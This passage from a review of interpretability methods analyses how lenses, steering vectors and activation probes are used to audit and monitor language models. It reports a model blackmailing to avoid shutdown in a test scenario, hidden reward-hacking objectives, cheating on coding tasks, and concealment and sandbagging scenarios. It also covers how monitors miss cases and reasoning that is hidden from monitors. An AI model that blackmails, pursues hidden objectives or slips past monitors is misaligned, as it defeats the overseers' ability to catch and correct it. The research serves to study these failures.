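The lens and steering agree in most of the 72 cases. The ten exceptions include one of the largest gaps in the study. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name capital cities, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy with the best of eight prompt wordings, while the answer appeared in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time. This task would not have looked promising by the thresholds in "Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed".

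Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears because their vectors have different effects. A vector for "Paris" pushes the model towards that answer whatever the prompt. A function vector for capitals is the same for every country, so it can't contain the answer itself, and the model has to supply *Paris* for France and *Tokyo* for Japan. The linear argument also leaves out the layers between the edit and the output. That is a fair approximation at layer 22 of 26 but a poor one at layer 4 of 32, where 28 layers after the edit can still change its effect.

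### Supplying an instruction

Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions, not answers. Translating them into tokens mostly gives fragments such as *deo* and *aday*, even when steering is over 90% accurate. But if a vector supplies an instruction, it is less surprising that the lens showed no answer before steering. Those readings came from runs in which Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, compared with 84% when the prompt included five examples. The vector is the difference between those two conditions, so it may add what the prompt without examples lacked.

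Every prompt already asked for the capital in some form, so the missing instruction may be closer to "answer now, in one word". Without it, a model might begin a longer sentence, and the activation at that point would favour the sentence's next word. On this view, steering makes the model compute or retrieve an answer rather than revealing one that was hidden in the activation.

Mistral-7B Instruct fits this account. On questions about the colours of objects, the right colour was in the lens's top ten 1.2% of the time before steering and 91.8% afterwards.

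Llama's results on capitals fit this explanation less well. After steering, the lens still had the right token in its top ten at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. Nadaf suggests that the vector redirects attention or the feedforward networks and leaves nothing for the lens to read. That can't explain the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. If the steered model was about to write *Paris*, the lens should have shown it there.

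The more likely reason is that steering and the lens were scored differently. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the capital's first token immediately. The model may have written something else first, or started the name with a different token. Nadaf also reported steering results for the best strength and layer, which favours steering.

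The nonlinear probe that closed five of the ten gaps could in principle show that the answer was present before steering. This is plausible for first letters and for categories such as "animal", because the same answers recur across many words. It is less convincing for capitals, which account for two of the five gaps. The probe was tested on countries that were absent from its training data, and it couldn't have learned to predict a capital that never appeared as a label. Its correct predictions for capitals probably come from first tokens that several capitals share.

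Like the repairs to the counting models, successful steering shows what a model can do after a change, but not what it did before. The prompts with five examples would allow a more direct test, since Llama answers most of them correctly without any edit. If the lens can't find the capital in those activations either, with both methods scored on the same token, the answer is in a form that the lens can't read. If removing the function vector's direction from the same activations lowers accuracy more than removing a random direction does, the unsteered model depends on something along that direction.

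## Using readouts to audit and monitor models

Developers use readouts to audit models and to monitor them. In an audit, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour or find a hidden tendency. A lens suits this job because it needs no labels, and the explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. A monitor checks many inputs or outputs for one known property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A probe suits monitoring because researchers can use labelled examples to measure how many cases it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

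### Audits with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to a well-known test in which the model plays a company's email assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. At the emails about the affair, the lens showed *leverage*, *scandal* and *black*, the start of *blackmail*. At the shutdown announcement, it showed *threat* and *survival*, and just before the model's reply, it showed *leverage*, *threatening* and *solution*. Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs on six versions of the test, so the words show that it represented the option but not that it was going to take it.

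The lens also showed *fake* and *fictional* early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors of 28 tokens, such as *fake*, *scenario* and *simulation*, from its activations. The share of runs that mentioned a test fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7%).

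Nanda objects that the ablation may only stop the model from writing these words. Once a model has written "this is a test", that statement becomes part of its input and affects what it does next, so suppressing the words could change its behaviour without affecting any unstated recognition of the test. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model attempted no blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it never mentioned a test. At a rate of 7%, about four of those runs would have included an attempt. Blocking the same words in the output without changing the activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

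In another audit, a second AI system told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, then returned made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored these results and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. At a position inside the false results, the J-lens showed *fake*, *injection*, *prompt* and *fraud*. This suggests that Opus took the results for a prompt injection, text planted in a model's input to manipulate it. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation from reading the transcript, and he considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

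Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The objective is to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?", the J-lens listed *reward* and *bias* among its top 25 tokens at the start of the response. Neither token appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

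This result impressed Nanda too, but he warns that training a model on a narrow objective may make it represent that objective constantly, which might not happen with an objective that arose by accident. The audit was also easier than a real one would be, because most of the top tokens were ordinary ones such as *ai*, *chat* and *assistant*, and Gurnee and colleagues already knew which two tokens to count.

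Words like *fake*, *secretly* and *trick* in a lens readout don't by themselves show that a model has learned to cheat. In one model trained to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed these words on ordinary coding prompts. But they were already prominent earlier in training, when the model had read documents about cheating and had not yet practised it.

Nanda judges the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. He expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur. Gurnee and colleagues note that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through the directions the lens reads, so an unremarkable reading doesn't rule out such behaviour. An auditor who finds *injection* in a reading should treat it as a lead to follow up with further prompts or interventions.

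### Rare cases and false alarms

A monitor for rare cases has to be very accurate, or most of its alarms will be false. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the probe catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

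In general, if *p* is the share of harmful requests, *c* the share of them that the probe catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Catching every harmful request would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, since 100 correct alarms out of 10,099 is still about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 49%.

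Even the original probe is useful as a filter, because it reduces a million requests to about 10,000 that a slower and more expensive classifier can check. If that classifier has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, about 90 of the 190 remaining alarms will be for harmful requests. However, the two together will miss about 10 of the 100 harmful requests, while the probe alone misses 5. In practice the gain will be smaller, since two classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same requests.

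### Probes for high-stakes and harmful requests

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect conversations in which the model's output could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The team trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as classifiers, and used about a millionth of the compute.

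At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. The team concludes that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users. The probe also reacted to individual words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without "emergency". Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probe may have learned to predict which cases GPT-4o labels high-stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels.

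Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a plain linear probe, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs |
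|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages its score over every token, and these inputs can contain close to a million tokens. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. This let the team train it on short inputs only. Training a similar probe directly on long inputs gave a slightly lower overall error but required 22 times the resources.

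The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash had an overall error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. Another probe had an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperforms all the language models. The most promising system uses the selected probe by default and passes only the uncertain cases, about 8% of requests, to Flash. It had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

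*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest misuse probe, which monitors Beam, a Reflection AI model that can work as an agent over long sessions. In such sessions, a monitor should find the harmful step and let the rest proceed, so the team divided conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and had a language model label them. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a small running memory as it reads each token. The team trained it on more than a million labelled chunks.

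They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. On new agent sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the same text, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks. This comparison is biased toward the probe, because the same procedure produced the labels for its training and for the test, while Kimi was given only a written policy. On single requests, which differ more from the training data, the probe caught 78.7%. There, the three language models in the test did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

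The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. But at that rate, if 1 session in 10,000 were malicious and the probe caught every one, fewer than 2% of the sessions it flagged would be malicious.

### From a good score to a working alarm

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor works at the threshold its users need. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor for AI agents with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 real cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. This can happen if a small group of harmless cases gets the highest scores. If 7.8% of harmless cases score above every real case and the rest score below every real case, the AUROC is 0.922, but any threshold low enough to catch a real case flags at least 7.8% of the harmless ones.

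The false alarm rate at a given threshold can also change between datasets. In the same study, thresholds intended for 10% false alarms produced 18.7–20.0% on the test data. Agents are harder to monitor because a false alarm can occur at every step of a task. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent steps, 39% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one. A developer therefore has to measure false alarms per task, which takes many separate harmless tasks. One of the study's benchmarks had only 23 harmless tasks for setting the threshold. Even if none of them had triggered an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

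Updating the monitored model can also invalidate a threshold, because the update changes the model's activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests this by keeping the probe and threshold fixed while the model changes. When Qwen2.5-7B was replaced with its instruction-tuned version, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two of the original. If a monitor already raises a hundred false alarms for each real one, doubling the false-alarm rate would still add a lot of review work.

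### Deception probes

Monitoring for deception would be especially valuable, because a deceptive model's output may look honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probe in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The training data are simple facts, such as a statement about the blue whale. Each fact appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the activations which instruction came before the fact. It skips the last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

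This probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complex scenarios, including ones where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a test. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, the average AUROC was only 0.689. On one set of questions, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

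Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 variants. The wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in their scores, and the choice of layer explained less than 3%. The best general-purpose wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose the wordings after seeing the test scores. Probes trained on the test scenarios themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Honest and deceptive responses are therefore easy to separate within one dataset, but a direction learned from one kind of deception often doesn't carry over to another.

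von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reasons in Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. They collected true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants and false ones that they gave in a role, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The two kinds of answer followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

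Another test separated truth from instruction-following. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama.

| Training examples | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
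| Facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions whose prompt demands a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most existing probes classified disobedient answers as lies, probably because honest answers in their training data usually also followed instructions. The new probe in the last row avoids this because its training data include true answers that break the rules. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data for that purpose, but its role-play results are evidence that it generalizes better. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other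 confounds remain. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests but scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that more complex probes gave no consistent improvement over logistic regression across types of lie. Transfer between topics also isn't enough to show that a probe detects deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history, but all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have recognized the template.

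### What "deception" labels measure

The labels may be the bigger problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The main danger is strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A false statement isn't enough to show strategic deception, because it can have other causes.

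A model's false answer may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A false answer may also be role-play. In one benchmark scenario, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

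A prompt can even change what the model treats as true. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, a different company's model, after a system prompt identified it as Qwen. The claim is false but arguably not a lie, because Gemini may be treating it as true.

Detecting known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes, is a more modest goal than detecting strategic deception. Researchers can produce examples more easily, and the detector would not have to identify a motive. But the detector would miss a model that misleads people with true statements, and researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives evidence that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

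Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Researchers can check these labels, but a flat-earther role-play counts as lying even when the user asked for it. The AUROC of 0.976 therefore measures how well the probe detects claims that the assistant would normally reject. The probe could help catch misinformation, but it doesn't measure intent.

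The probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its training statements are all true, and the label records only whether the prompt told the model to pretend to be deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect intent to deceive, but a probe could also score well by detecting that the model is playing a dishonest character. They cite earlier work in which these probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

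Developers can estimate a misuse probe's error rates because people can read a request and decide whether it breaks a written policy. For strategic deception, nobody can yet estimate *c* and *f* in the alarm formula with any confidence.

### Reasoning that isn't in words

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text. Continuous-thought models instead feed an activation back in as the next input without first turning it into a word, so a monitor has to read activations. Nanda doubts how well lenses would work on such models, because long training could move their activations away from directions that correspond to words, which lenses need but probes don't.

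In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested probes on a small continuous-thought model based on GPT-2, trained on stories about moral choices with two special tokens, T and O. When the prompt contained T, the model learned to reason towards an immoral action, but it usually gave an immoral answer only if the prompt also contained O. Ramjee trained the probe to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with O alone, which lead to different answers. He then tested it on prompts with T alone and prompts with neither token. The model gave moral answers to both kinds over 90% of the time.

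The probe's accuracy fell at every step, from 89.4% on the first of six reasoning steps to 58.3% on the last (chance is 50%). Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something harmful early and then suppressing it, and recommends monitoring the early steps.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. T is present in only one of the two conditions, both when the probe is trained and when it is tested, so the probe may be detecting traces of that token, and those traces could also fade over the six steps. To check, one could train a second model in which T has no effect on the reasoning and repeat the procedure. If the probe transferred equally well there, it would be detecting the token and not the harmful reasoning.
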